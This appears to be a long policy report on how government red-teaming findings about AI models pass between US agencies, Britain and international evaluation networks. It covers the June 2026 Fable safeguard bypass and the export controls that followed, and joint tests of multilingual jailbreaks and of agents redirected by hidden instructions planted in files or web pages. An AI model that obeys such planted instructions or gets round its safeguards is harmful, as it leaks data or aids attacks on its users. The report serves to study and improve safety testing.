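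The White House would not disclose what was in its framework for testing AI models, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. The framework was still confidential in September. Neither the government nor the companies had to release the results of a review, or even say that one had taken place, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had submitted its Astra model and called the process "productive". The Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, asked the White House to publish the framework.

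There are good reasons to keep the test questions secret, but weaker ones for hiding the rest. Knowing that a model is "covered" is of little use to officials at an agency outside the group unless they also know roughly what the threshold means. Publishing a general description of the threshold would help them without spoiling the test. It would also make clear that a low score on cyberattacks is no reassurance about biological weapons.

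### Gold Eagle

The White House announced the clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, on July 14, twelve days after the order's deadline. The Treasury, CISA and the Department of War run it with companies that volunteer, according to The National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026). SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reported that, at launch, the administration had not said which agency would manage it day to day, how it would protect sensitive data or how it would fit with CISA's existing programs. NDTV reported that the Commerce Department was taking part but CAISI was not.

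In August, CISA and the Treasury launched Gold Eagle, software to handle the growing number of reports of flaws that people find with AI. CISA already had a coordinated disclosure platform called VINCE, where people who find a flaw work with the companies that can fix it before the public learns of it. Gold Eagle checks reports and removes duplicates, and those that qualify become cases in VINCE, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (2026). Removing duplicates matters because companies that use similar models to test the same program are likely to find many of the same flaws.

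Experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) thought the government had promised too much, though they expected the clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, to help organizations decide which flaws to fix first. The clearinghouse also can't order anyone to fix a flaw.

The main limit of Gold Eagle for red-teamers is that it handles flaws that AI helps people find in ordinary software, such as a bug in a web browser, but not flaws in AI models, such as a way around a chatbot's filters. One test can reveal both kinds. If testers check a model's hacking ability on real software and it finds a new bug, they can send the bug to Gold Eagle. They would have to share their finding that the model is good at discovering bugs through TRAINS or the NSA's process, and they would send whatever they learned about its safeguards to the developer,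 so each group could end up with only part of the results.

### The Super Intelligence Force

In October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, another body that could bring these pieces together. It coordinates the government's dealings with AI companies, infrastructure operators and public interest groups. It reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to CNN's *Trump announces leadership of AI task force* (2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, with three vice chairs from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's research office and the government's personnel office.

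The Super Intelligence Force has 120 days to report to the president, so its report would be due around the start of February 2027 if the count began with the announcement. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, its charter has it consider whether AI companies should be legally required to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to get around their safeguards. This would be a large change, because developers now choose whether to share such information. But the requirement would mainly bring more reports into the government, without determining which agencies could read them.

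Geller (2026) reported in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that CISA has no place on the task force. This is odd because CISA runs the government's main channel for software flaws and is supposed to know the infrastructure operators the task force will talk to. None of the four leaders comes from CAISI. Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies, which may make it easier for secret findings to reach the top of the government. The informal reports that officials want from CAISI can be fast, but they depend on someone remembering to pass the information on.

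### The June 2026 restrictions on Mythos and Fable

The best test so far of whether these channels affect decisions came ten days after Trump signed the order. Anthropic released two versions of one model on June 9. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that before the release, the US government, UK AISI and others spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable's safeguards, and that none found a method that broke them broadly. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable and approved its release, according to The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

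Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic, found a way around Fable's safeguards and got it to identify flaws in software. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with the administration. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was the first senior official to hear of it, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

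Amazon's findings had reached the White House by the next morning. Cai and Haslett (2026) reported in *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* that officials checked them with the NSA and felt they had "proof". Bessent, the national cyber director Sean Cairncross, the commerce secretary Howard Lutnick and others then spoke to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in three calls. Amodei argued that the bypass was specific and much less dangerous than one that removed all protections. According to Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, later said that Amodei had refused to fix the bypass.

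That evening Lutnick ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreign nationals access to either model without a license. Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationalities, so it shut both models down for everyone. Lutnick used a 2018 export control law. The order's ban on mandatory licensing did not prevent this, because it applies only to the order's section on frontier models. An expert told Reuters that the Commerce Department had never used this power before, and others doubted that it covers a model that customers use over the internet.

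#### Did CAISI's results matter?

The order of events supports Transformer's view that CAISI's results had little influence on the decision. The warning came from a private company and went to the Treasury, although CAISI is officially the industry's main point of contact for testing. Officials asked the NSA for a second opinion. Cai and Haslett don't name Chris Fall, CAISI's director at the time, among the people on the calls, and his technical meetings with Anthropic began the following Monday, after the models had gone offline.

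The officials were arguably right to put the earlier tests aside. Those tests had found no broad way around the safeguards, but Amazon later found a narrow one, and new evidence of a failure should count for more than any number of earlier attempts that found nothing.

An official who knows that a bypass exists still has to ask what an attacker gains from it. Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that less capable models found the same software flaws, and that all eight models it tested could write the same demonstration code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but cybersecurity experts also wrote in an open letter that other leading models had the same issue, according to Axios. CAISI was well placed to settle the question because it has agreements with several developers and no product to defend. It could probably have run Amazon's examples on a few competing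 models within a day or two. Nobody has reported that CAISI did this before Lutnick sent his letter.

Anthropic also complained about how little the government told it. Lutnick's letter gave no details of the security concern, and Anthropic wrote on June 12 that it had received only verbal evidence. The company had to work out for itself which report the government was relying on. The safeguard finding had gone from Amazon to the Treasury, the White House and the NSA within about a day, while Anthropic, which needed the details most, still had to guess what they were.

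The bypass may have been only part of the reason. According to The Straits Times, Lutnick wrote that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. Semafor reported a concern about Chinese access to Mythos, but Anthropic says nobody raised that concern with it. Hoefer (2026) warned in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that almost everything known about the decision in mid-June was second-hand, much of it from people with a stake in the story. If worries about China drove the decision, a better safeguard test might not have changed it.

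#### How the models came back

CAISI had more influence on the terms of the models' return. Anthropic sent engineers to Washington and argued that it had already solved the problem. A US official told Axios that CAISI and the NSA found the changes inadequate, which led to further fixes, and that the heads of various agencies then approved them one by one. Lutnick restored access to Mythos for a list of trusted partners on June 26. He lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned on July 1.

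Anthropic gives a more flattering account, writing that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Both accounts could be true, since safeguards can be strong overall and still have one flaw that a first repair didn't fix. Without a published assessment from CAISI, outsiders can't easily tell which account is more accurate.

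The final version included a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, according to Anthropic. The testers' findings therefore probably did change the product, though the filter also blocks more harmless requests from programmers. But politics still mattered. Transformer reports that Bessent and Wiles pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on reopening access, and that CAISI was only peripherally involved when the administration delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

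Personal rivalries probably made it harder for any one office to take charge. Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross lacked urgency, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). An agency with a finding to share in June would not have known which of them to contact.

#### Judging how bad a bypass is

Officials and Anthropic disagreed less about what Amazon had done than about how much it mattered. Anthropic has since proposed that the industry score each bypass on four questions:

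- How far does it take the user beyond what other available tools can do?
- How many different kinds of attack does it work for?
- How much effort does it take to turn it into a real attack?
- How easily could someone else find it?

Amazon, Microsoft and Google are among the companies helping to draft the scheme. If Anthropic's tests are right, the Fable bypass would have scored very low on the first question. A shared score would let an agency pass on the seriousness of a finding without the technique, which would be better than sharing either the word "jailbreak" or a full transcript. But the companies that write the scale will also be judged by it. CAISI or the NSA should at least check the scores on serious cases, particularly on the first question, because developers will be tempted to say that competitors' models are just as bad.

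Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to its models and safeguards, to report significant bypasses quickly, and to send new safeguards for testing. It would notify the "appropriate government counterparts", but after June it isn't obvious who they are.

### How Britain does it

UK AISI has a shorter path to decision-makers. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, so a worrying result can reach the prime minister through someone who understands how the testers got it. In September 2025 the government appointed a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency, as the institute's interim director. UK AISI also works with the National Cyber Security Centre, the part of GCHQ that helps organizations defend their computers, and the institute's work feeds into regulation, according to Transformer.

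Suppose UK AISI finds that a new model can break into a type of network that many hospitals use. The National Cyber Security Centre can use that finding to advise hospitals, and Leung can explain to the prime minister why it matters. In the United States, CAISI could tell CISA through TRAINS, and CISA could advise hospitals in much the same way. The two countries differ more in how results reach the top of government. CAISI's director had no second job comparable to Leung's, and the officials who made the June decision turned to the NSA.

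UK AISI also has more than three times CAISI's staff, so it can more easily spare people to explain results to other departments. This may matter as much as the formal links, because a small team with a dozen models waiting to be tested will tend to put off writing a careful summary for another agency.

The British route is vulnerable because it relies on particular people. If Leung left one of her two posts, the link would end unless the government appointed a successor to both. A taskforce like TRAINS should survive such changes more easily, and TRAINS kept growing through a change of president, a new name for its parent office and several changes of director.

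It's also hard to say how much influence UK AISI's findings have. Transformer's evidence is about posts and partnerships, and includes no case in which a test result changed a minister's mind. British ministers also have less power over American models. When Anthropic shut down Fable in June, British customers lost it too, whatever UK AISI had told ministers about its safeguards.

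## How do results move between governments?

UK AISI and CAISI have had an agreement to exchange information since April 2024, when both were about five months old. UK AISI has good reason to want CAISI's findings, because British ministers have to protect hospitals and banks from misuse of models that American companies build. CAISI is the smaller of the two and would benefit from UK AISI's help.

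### The UK-US memorandum

The agreement is a memorandum of understanding, which records what governments intend to do and is not a treaty. According to the summary in the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), the institutes intended to:

- develop a shared approach to testing models, including methods, infrastructure and procedures
- run at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model
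- work together on technical safety research
- explore exchanges of staff
- share information "across the breadth of their activities", within the limits of national laws and contracts

The promise to share information is broad enough to cover safeguard findings and techniques as well as scores, but the exception for contracts narrows it considerably. Much of what either institute knows about unreleased models comes from agreements with the developers, so a developer can use its contract with CAISI to keep a finding from the UK institute. The institutes avoid this problem when a developer gives both of them access and they test the model together.

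Within nine months of the memorandum's signing, the US and UK AI safety institutes had done more than it required. After testing Claude 3.5 Sonnet together, they jointly tested OpenAI's o1 before its release and published the results in December 2024. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) uses the o1 test to illustrate what it calls collaboration, in which states pursue a goal jointly. In coordination, states agree on a goal but work toward it separately. Most agreements between governments about AI provide only for coordination.

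#### Does it still operate?

The memorandum is still in place, though the governments that made it have left office. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (September 2025) reported that both companies had improved their security because of evaluations CAISI completed in partnership with UK AISI.

A week earlier, the two governments had signed a wider technology agreement at Chequers, the prime minister's country house. Under one clause of the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Between the Government of the United States of America*, CAISI and UK AISI are to work on measurement and standards, improve understanding of what the most advanced models can do, and exchange staff. The clause doesn't mention safeguards, and it is much vaguer about sharing information than the 2024 text.

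This newer agreement was to take effect alongside progress on a separate trade deal, and that link to trade led the United States to suspend it in December 2025. According to the Washington Examiner's *US pauses 'historic' technology agreement with UK over trade concerns* (2025), Britain attributed the suspension to American demands for trade concessions in other areas. Free Malaysia Today's *UK looks to restart cooperation after US suspends tech deal* (2025) reported that American officials were frustrated over British rules on food and industrial goods, and that Britain wanted to resume talks promptly.

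The suspension should not have affected the 2024 memorandum, since the newer agreement left existing ones in place. In mid-2026 Transformer wrote that CAISI and UK AISI "technically" still had a memorandum to share research and model testing, which suggests some doubt about how much they were using it. The institutes' joint work, including an analysis of a red-teaming competition, is a more encouraging sign. CAISI has been ordered to stop publishing its assessments, but those orders don't by themselves stop it from sending them to the British government, so British officials may now know more about some American models than the American public does.

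The arrangement works best when both institutes can test the same model, but a developer can prevent that. In September 2026, The Business Times' *UK’s Burnham to announce new AI defence partnership with US* cited reports that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from UK AISI. If CAISI had tested that model, its results would have been more useful than usual to British officials, who couldn't produce their own. But the results would also have been harder to get, because Anthropic could have refused CAISI permission to share them.

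The defense partnership in the article's title is a separate arrangement between a British military taskforce and the AI office of the US Department of War. Its stated aim is to deliver compatible AI systems faster. The two militaries will probably need to tell each other how well those systems resist attack, but the announcement did not set up an exchange of test results.

### Britain and Canada

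Britain's renewed agreement with Canada, announced on October 13, 2026, is more explicit about what the partners will exchange. According to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), the two countries will hold regular exchanges on the capabilities of advanced models, emerging risks, evaluation methods and good practice. They will also explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, but they have not yet committed to joint testing. The agreement builds on a 2024 partnership between the two countries' institutes.

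The countries also plan to use "appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting". The Five Eyes are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, whose intelligence agencies have shared secrets for decades. These agencies already have secure networks, cleared staff and agreed rules for handling each other's documents, which a young testing institute would take years to put in place.

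Suppose UK AISI finds that a new model can attack a type of control system used in power stations. It could warn Canada's security agencies through a Five Eyes channel and separately tell the Canadian AI Safety Institute how it built the test network. The Canadian testers might then receive the method without the finding that made it urgent, unless someone in Ottawa gave them both. The same problem occurs between agencies in Washington.

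Most countries with an AI institute are outside the Five Eyes. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, France and Kenya need some other way to learn from British and American testers, and so does the EU.

### The international network

Governments can also share results through a network of institutes, which they agreed to form at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Its members first met in San Francisco that November. The founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The EU takes part through its AI Office, which is a regulator.

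In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its coordinator. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* says the change reflects long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* describes a shift toward strengthening the science behind evaluation.

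Politics probably contributed to the name change too. The British and American institutes had already dropped "safety" from their names, and CAISI, the American one, was supposed to resist foreign regulation. CAISI can more easily stay in a network devoted to measurement. The new name also describes the work more accurately, because the members had used their joint tests mostly to study how to measure models and had learned little new about any particular danger.

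The network ran three joint tests in its first year:

| | Pilot, November 2024 | Multilingual test, February 2025 | Agent test, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders | United States, Britain, Singapore | Singapore, with Japan and Britain | Singapore for fraud and data leaks; Britain for cyberattacks |
| Models tested | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B | For fraud and leaks, one closed and one open-weight model, both unnamed |
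| Tasks | Three public benchmarks | About 700 prompts covering five kinds of harm | 156 fraud and leak tasks, plus separate cyberattack tasks |
| Languages | 14, in one of the benchmarks | 10 | 9, for fraud and leaks |

### The pilot: one model, three scores

Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes a pilot to find out whether the institutes could run the same test and get the same answer, which at first they could not. The pilot used an open-weight model and public benchmarks that modern models had nearly mastered, so no member had to reveal anything confidential.

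One benchmark consisted of school arithmetic problems. All three institutes tested the same model, gave it eight worked examples and had it reason step by step. The American and Singaporean teams even used the same examples. Yet the model scored 89.9% in Singapore's test, 94.8% in Britain's and 96.4% in America's.

The teams shared their code and the model's answers and read the transcripts together to find the cause. They traced the differences to the limit on answer length and to the way their software picked the final number from the text. A tight limit can cut the model off before it reaches its answer, and marking software that looks for the number in one place can miss it in another. In both cases the model loses marks for arithmetic it may have done correctly. After the teams fixed these problems, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

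The teams also tested reading comprehension, including some questions the text didn't answer, to see whether the model would make something up. This time they deliberately used different instructions. The American team spent extra time refining its instructions and had the model reason before answering, while the others gave basic directions. The model scored 82.7 in the American team's test, 77.5 in Singapore's and 73.3 in Britain's, on a scale that rewards both accuracy and completeness.

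Each score in this case was a fair result for the effort behind it, so there was no bug to fix. An ally that read only the British figure would think the model weaker than an ally that read only the American one, and the gap of more than nine points is larger than many differences between competing models. The teams responded by reporting a range of results across different approaches. They also discussed writing down their methods before a test and agreeing on how to report negative results.

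The US institute ran the remaining benchmark, which tests a model in fourteen languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. But the American team had supplied all its worked examples in English, so part of the gap may have come from the test. Members concluded that native speakers should help, and included them in the next exercise.

### The multilingual test

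In the multilingual test, the institutes examined whether a model that refuses a harmful request in English also refuses it in other languages. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes published *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) at the time of the Paris summit in February 2025. Vij, Chua and colleagues published the full account, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), almost a year later.

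The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its rules). Members translated more than 6,000 prompts from English into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. Singapore ran the models, and another AI model judged whether each response was acceptable. People at the institutes then judged the responses in their own languages, and their verdicts overruled the AI judge's.

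Safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English. On average, 85.1% of one model's responses and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable, and each language stayed within about 10 to 15% of the English result. Protection against jailbreaking was weakest. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model responded acceptably to only about half of the attempts. On privacy, however, English trailed the best-performing language by about 8 points for one model and 14 for the other.

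The human markers disagreed with the AI judge on 18.9% of the Japanese responses, 15.0% of the Telugu ones and 10.6% of the Mandarin ones. In the most common kind of disagreement, a model had opened with a warning and then given the harmful help anyway, and the judge had rated the response safe because of the warning. A government that relied on the AI judge alone would therefore have overrated the safeguards, by different amounts in different languages.

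Some of the disagreements were about law and culture. The Canadian institute, which handled Cantonese, had the prompts translated for Hong Kong but marked the answers as they would apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt was meant to test whether a model would help someone infringe the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. Eliot died in 1965, and the copyright expired in Canada at the start of 2016, so there was no copyright there to infringe. An institute in another country could correctly have marked the same answer differently.

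Japan and Australia ran the Japanese and Mandarin prompts themselves to check whether a slightly different computing setup changed the results. Otherwise, the published figures come from one run in each language, with few people marking the responses. Vij and colleagues call the figures indicative, which gives developers reason to look harder at jailbreaking in Korean, but the data are too limited to rank the ten languages.

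### The agent test

The July 2025 test moved from chatbots to agents. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Singapore tested whether agents would commit fraud or leak sensitive information. Some tasks were openly malicious. In others, the user's request was harmless, but a file or web page the agent read contained hidden instructions to steal data or money. A few were just ambiguous, such as sending a document to one of two people with the same name. The email accounts, banks and other tools were simulated.

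Both agents did badly, with the larger, closed model passing about 46% of the tasks on average across the languages and the smaller, open-weight one about 23%. English had only a small advantage overall, and none for the smaller model.

These figures are easy to misread because an agent could fail a task without doing anything dangerous. It failed if it refused a harmless task and, on some tasks, if it couldn't get its tools to work. When tested in English, agents couldn't complete about 30% of the harmless tasks. The pass rate therefore reflects both safeguards and capability, and a 23% pass rate doesn't mean that the model behaved dangerously the other 77% of the time. A less capable agent may also look safer on the malicious tasks than it would if it were more competent.

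Translation also caused failures that were not the agent's fault. Members had to translate about 1,000 software tools and 1,200 tasks, and sometimes a name changed in the task but not in the tool, which made the tool fail. Each language had only 156 tasks, so a difference of two percentage points equals about three tasks.

Several institutes added experiments to the main test. South Korea varied the setting that controls how random a model's answers are and found no significant effect. It also found that larger models usually passed more often than smaller ones, except in one family of models on the fraud tasks. France noticed that the instructions for the AI judge told it to identify the type of task it was marking, which the testers already knew, so France wrote a simpler version.

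The AI judges again disagreed with the human markers, one on 15 to 36% of tasks and the other on 23 to 41%, depending on the language. They were usually too lenient, except in Mandarin, where both were stricter than the markers.

The cyberattack tests ran separately. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025) reports that the EU AI Office was one of the three members that ran them. At a later meeting in Seoul, the network drafted international guidance, and UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* links to the resulting document on good practice.

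### Mostly method

Of the kinds of information described earlier, the network's members have mainly exchanged good practice, test materials and software. They also shared results, sometimes in great detail, but about models and tasks that carried little risk. The pilot teams showed each other complete transcripts of tests on school arithmetic, whereas complete transcripts of a break-in would be dangerous to share.

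Singapore and Britain also release their testing programs, Moonshot and Inspect, for free. The pilot used both, partly to see how well they worked together. The multilingual prompts are on Moonshot's public site, so a university in Brazil can use them as easily as the Japanese government can. For most of this material, membership matters less for getting the files than for joining the weekly calls, where people explain why their numbers differ.

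The members were more careful about linking results to companies. Vij and colleagues name the two models in the multilingual test but don't say which scored 85.1%. This gives the companies only limited protection, because anyone with enough computing power could rerun the test with the open-weight models and public prompts. The agent report doesn't name its models, so an outsider can't rerun its test on the closed one.

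The institutes that ran the tests knew which models they were testing, so they had a little more information than the public. None of the published accounts describes members passing each other a working attack on a commercial model, or a warning about an unreleased one. Such exchanges could happen without publicity, but the network would be poorly suited to them. A developer that lets CAISI test an unreleased model is unlikely to want ten governments to see the results, especially when one member can fine it.

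The United States also seems to have stepped back. Its institute helped lead the pilot, but the reports on the multilingual and agent tests don't list it among the participants. It's hard to tell whether this was a political choice or whether its small staff had other priorities. This was a considerable loss for the other members, because the American institute has agreements with most of the companies they would like to know about.

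#### Who gets to choose the test

Members do not have equal influence over the joint tests. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) examines Kenya's part in the multilingual test and classifies the project as "extractive collaboration". Kenya marked the Kiswahili responses and wrote the analysis, but it did not choose the models, define the measures or repeat the evaluation. Singapore built the tools and led the work.

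The criticism is fair about who made the decisions, but it probably understates what Kenya could do afterwards, because anyone could download the models and prompts and test them again without Singapore's permission. Paying for the computers and staff would have been harder. Kenya had a larger role in the agent test, where it wrote ten new fraud tasks, including some on phishing and impersonation, and the tools to run them.

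The member that chooses a test determines what the others learn from it. Kenyan officials, for example, may care more about mobile phone fraud than about the copyright of English poems. If Singapore or Britain chooses the tests, Kenya gets reliable results, but possibly on questions it would not have chosen.

### Governments that do not trust each other

The network's founding members are all on reasonably good terms, but the United States and China, which lead the world in building advanced models, are not. Each would benefit if the other's models were safe, because a criminal in a third country can use either country's models.

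Rivals have shared safety knowledge before. Bucknall and colleagues write that in the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. The locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked, and Americans were safer if Soviet weapons had them too.

The paper considers four ways in which cooperation on AI safety could backfire. It could make AI more capable everywhere, or help a rival catch up. It could expose other secrets, such as weaknesses in a country's power grid. And it could give a rival the chance to do damage directly, for example by hiding a back door in shared software. The authors then compare four areas of work against those risks:

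| Area | Example | Main worry between rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Checking a claim about how much computing power a developer used | Inspectors may see more than they came for |
| Protocols and good practice | A common definition of an AI incident | A government may push rules that favor its own companies |
| Infrastructure | Shared testing software or computers | A rival may tamper with it or use it to build better models |
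| Evaluations | Joint tests of dangerous capabilities | Testers may reveal techniques or secret knowledge |

Bucknall and colleagues judge that rivals can cooperate more easily on verification and protocols than on infrastructure and evaluations. In verification, the parties can agree in advance what an inspector is allowed to learn. For example, under the Open Skies Treaty, countries flew over each other's territory with cameras whose sharpness they had agreed on. Protocols are easier because they mostly contain information that everyone already has.

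Red-teaming is a type of evaluation. To find out how dangerous a model might become, testers need to be good at elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can, but a rival that learned their methods could use them to improve its own models. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which testers found useful for measuring what models could do and some developers later built into their products. A precise test of a dangerous ability can also help someone trying to give a model that ability, because it shows whether each change worked.

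The paper suggests that rivals could cooperate on making tests reliable, or on testing whether models produce false or biased content, without revealing much. That seems right, and the risk also depends on the specific information shared. The pilot's lesson about length limits and marking software is good practice, and American testers would lose almost nothing if Chinese testers learned it. They would lose much more by handing over a technique that gets past the filters on American models. It's therefore better to decide item by item than to accept or reject all cooperation on evaluations.

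The paper examines the risks of cooperation and leaves the study of its benefits to other researchers. Rivals can work together safely in an area and still gain little from it. Two governments could agree on the definition of an incident, for instance, without learning what each other's models can do.

Washington and Beijing had had limited official contact on AI when the paper appeared. Their presidents first discussed AI at a meeting in 2023. Officials held a dedicated dialogue in Geneva in May 2024, and that November the presidents agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. This was closer to coordination than collaboration. Scientists had much more contact. Since 2017, American AI safety researchers had had more co-authors in China than in any other foreign country, and both countries took part in an international scientific report on advanced AI, which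 had an interim version published in 2024.

Governments can also learn about a rival's models without any agreement. CAISI tests Chinese models, and anyone can download the open-weight ones. Chinese officials, in turn, can read GAO's published report on chatbots. A warning that a Chinese model has weak safeguards could even help Beijing if Chinese developers believed it and fixed the safeguards. But they might reasonably doubt a rival government's finding unless it included enough detail about the method for them to check it.

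### The Manchester Compact

The most ambitious current proposal for bringing rival governments into the exchange comes from Britain. On November 30, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that he wanted the G20, which includes the United States, China and Russia, to agree on a "Manchester Compact". Britain holds the G20 presidency in 2027 and will host the leaders in Manchester on November 27 and 28.

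According to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*, Burnham proposed four safeguards:

- Humans should stay in control of AI systems and be able to intervene.
- Developers should be open about risks and report incidents.
- Independent experts should assess how well companies manage those risks.
- AI should benefit the public.

The safeguard on openness bears most directly on red-teaming. Test findings concern harm that hasn't happened yet, unlike incident reports, so an obligation to be open about risks could cover them. But a general statement about a model's dangers might also satisfy it. If developers told only their own governments, the compact would add little to the exchange between countries. If they told the public, they'd have strong reasons to keep the details vague.

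UK AISI is expected to publish proposed technical standards for discussion before the G20's next meeting, in Miami. Standards resemble what Bucknall and colleagues call protocols, so Britain has picked one of the easier subjects for rivals to cooperate on. Independent assessment would be harder. China would probably not let British testers examine its best unreleased models, and Washington might object to British testing as foreign regulation.

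Burnham drew on a letter from UK AISI, which warned that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee them, but stressed that this was highly uncertain. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that the institute also found no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. Burnham acknowledged that the world couldn't wait a year for the summit before acting.

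Banks and other industries that depend on the same software in many countries have an interest in faster cooperation. Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI* (2026) reports that the week before Burnham spoke, Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey called for more international cooperation on testing new models.

The G20 may be able to agree on incident reporting soonest. Burnham told the committee that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre received more reports of AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Other countries can't easily compare their figures with Britain's without knowing what the British counted as AI-assisted. A common definition would let governments see whether attacks were rising everywhere or only in one place, and they could publish totals without naming victims or describing how the attackers got in.

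## Which rules decide who may see a result?

When CAISI and a weapons scientist test an unreleased model together, the NSA, UK AISI and the developer may all want to see the result. Different rules apply to each of them, and lawmakers and officials wrote most of those rules long before chatbot red-teaming began.

| Rule | Who sets it | What it blocks | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security classification | The president | Access by anyone without a clearance and a need to know | Law |
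| Restricted Data | Congress; the Energy Department applies it | The same, for nuclear weapons information, whoever produced it | Law |
| Originator control | The director of national intelligence | Passing classified intelligence on without the source's consent | Binding on intelligence agencies |
| Confidentiality terms | The developer and the agency | Whatever they agree to keep private | Contract, with some law behind it |
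| Traffic Light Protocol | An association of security teams | Passing a message beyond the group its label names | Custom |
| Freedom-of-information exemptions | Legislatures | Release to a member of the public who asks | Law, though agencies may often release anyway |
| Article 78 of the EU AI Act | The EU | Disclosure of business secrets and sensitive information by officials | Law |

### Security classification

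*Executive Order 13526*, which Barack Obama signed in 2009, sets the American rules on classified information. It still applied in August 2026, according to *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026) by the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which supervises classification across the government.

Officials can classify information only if they have classification authority and can describe the damage that disclosure could cause. The information must also fall into one of eight categories, which include weapons of mass destruction and weaknesses in systems that matter to national security. Finally, the government must own the information, control it or have had it produced. CAISI's findings meet this last condition. A finding that OpenAI's staff make about their own model normally doesn't, so the company could publish it even if a government tester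 had found the same thing and classified it.

Information is classified as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret if its disclosure could cause damage, serious damage or exceptionally grave damage, respectively. To read it, a person needs a clearance, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a "need to know", meaning that their official work requires the information. An NSA analyst who studies foreign radar therefore may not read a classified test of a model's knowledge of toxins, even with a Top Secret clearance.

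The order also bars officials from classifying information to hide a mistake, avoid embarrassment or restrain competition, and requires them to leave it unclassified if they have significant doubts about the need to classify it. An agency couldn't lawfully classify a result just because its test was sloppy or because the finding would hurt an American company's sales.

These limits are hard to enforce quickly. Officials who hold a document can challenge its classification, and members of the public can ask for a review. Appeals go to a panel of senior officials, which had more than 1,200 cases waiting in August 2026. More than half had reached the panel because an agency missed its decision deadline, according to ISOO. A safeguard finding could easily be out of date before the panel considered it.

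If officials can't settle on an earlier date for declassifying information, they normally classify it for 10 years, and can extend that to 25. The order also lets them name an event instead of a date, so they could classify a safeguard finding only until the developer fixes the weakness. That would suit AI red-teaming much better than the default, because 10 years is a very long time for most results.

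Officials can also classify a collection of facts that are individually harmless, such as the full list of questions that a weapons laboratory asks a chatbot. An agency that released such questions one at a time could eventually reveal the whole list.

An agency that receives classified information may pass it to another agency whose staff meet the three conditions, unless the source has marked it otherwise. Sharing it with a foreign government requires a basis in law, a presidential instruction or the source's consent. The order presumes that leaking a foreign government's information harms national security, and it requires American officials to protect that information at least as well as the sender requires. These protections would apply if UK AISI sent CAISI a secret finding.

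### Nuclear weapons information

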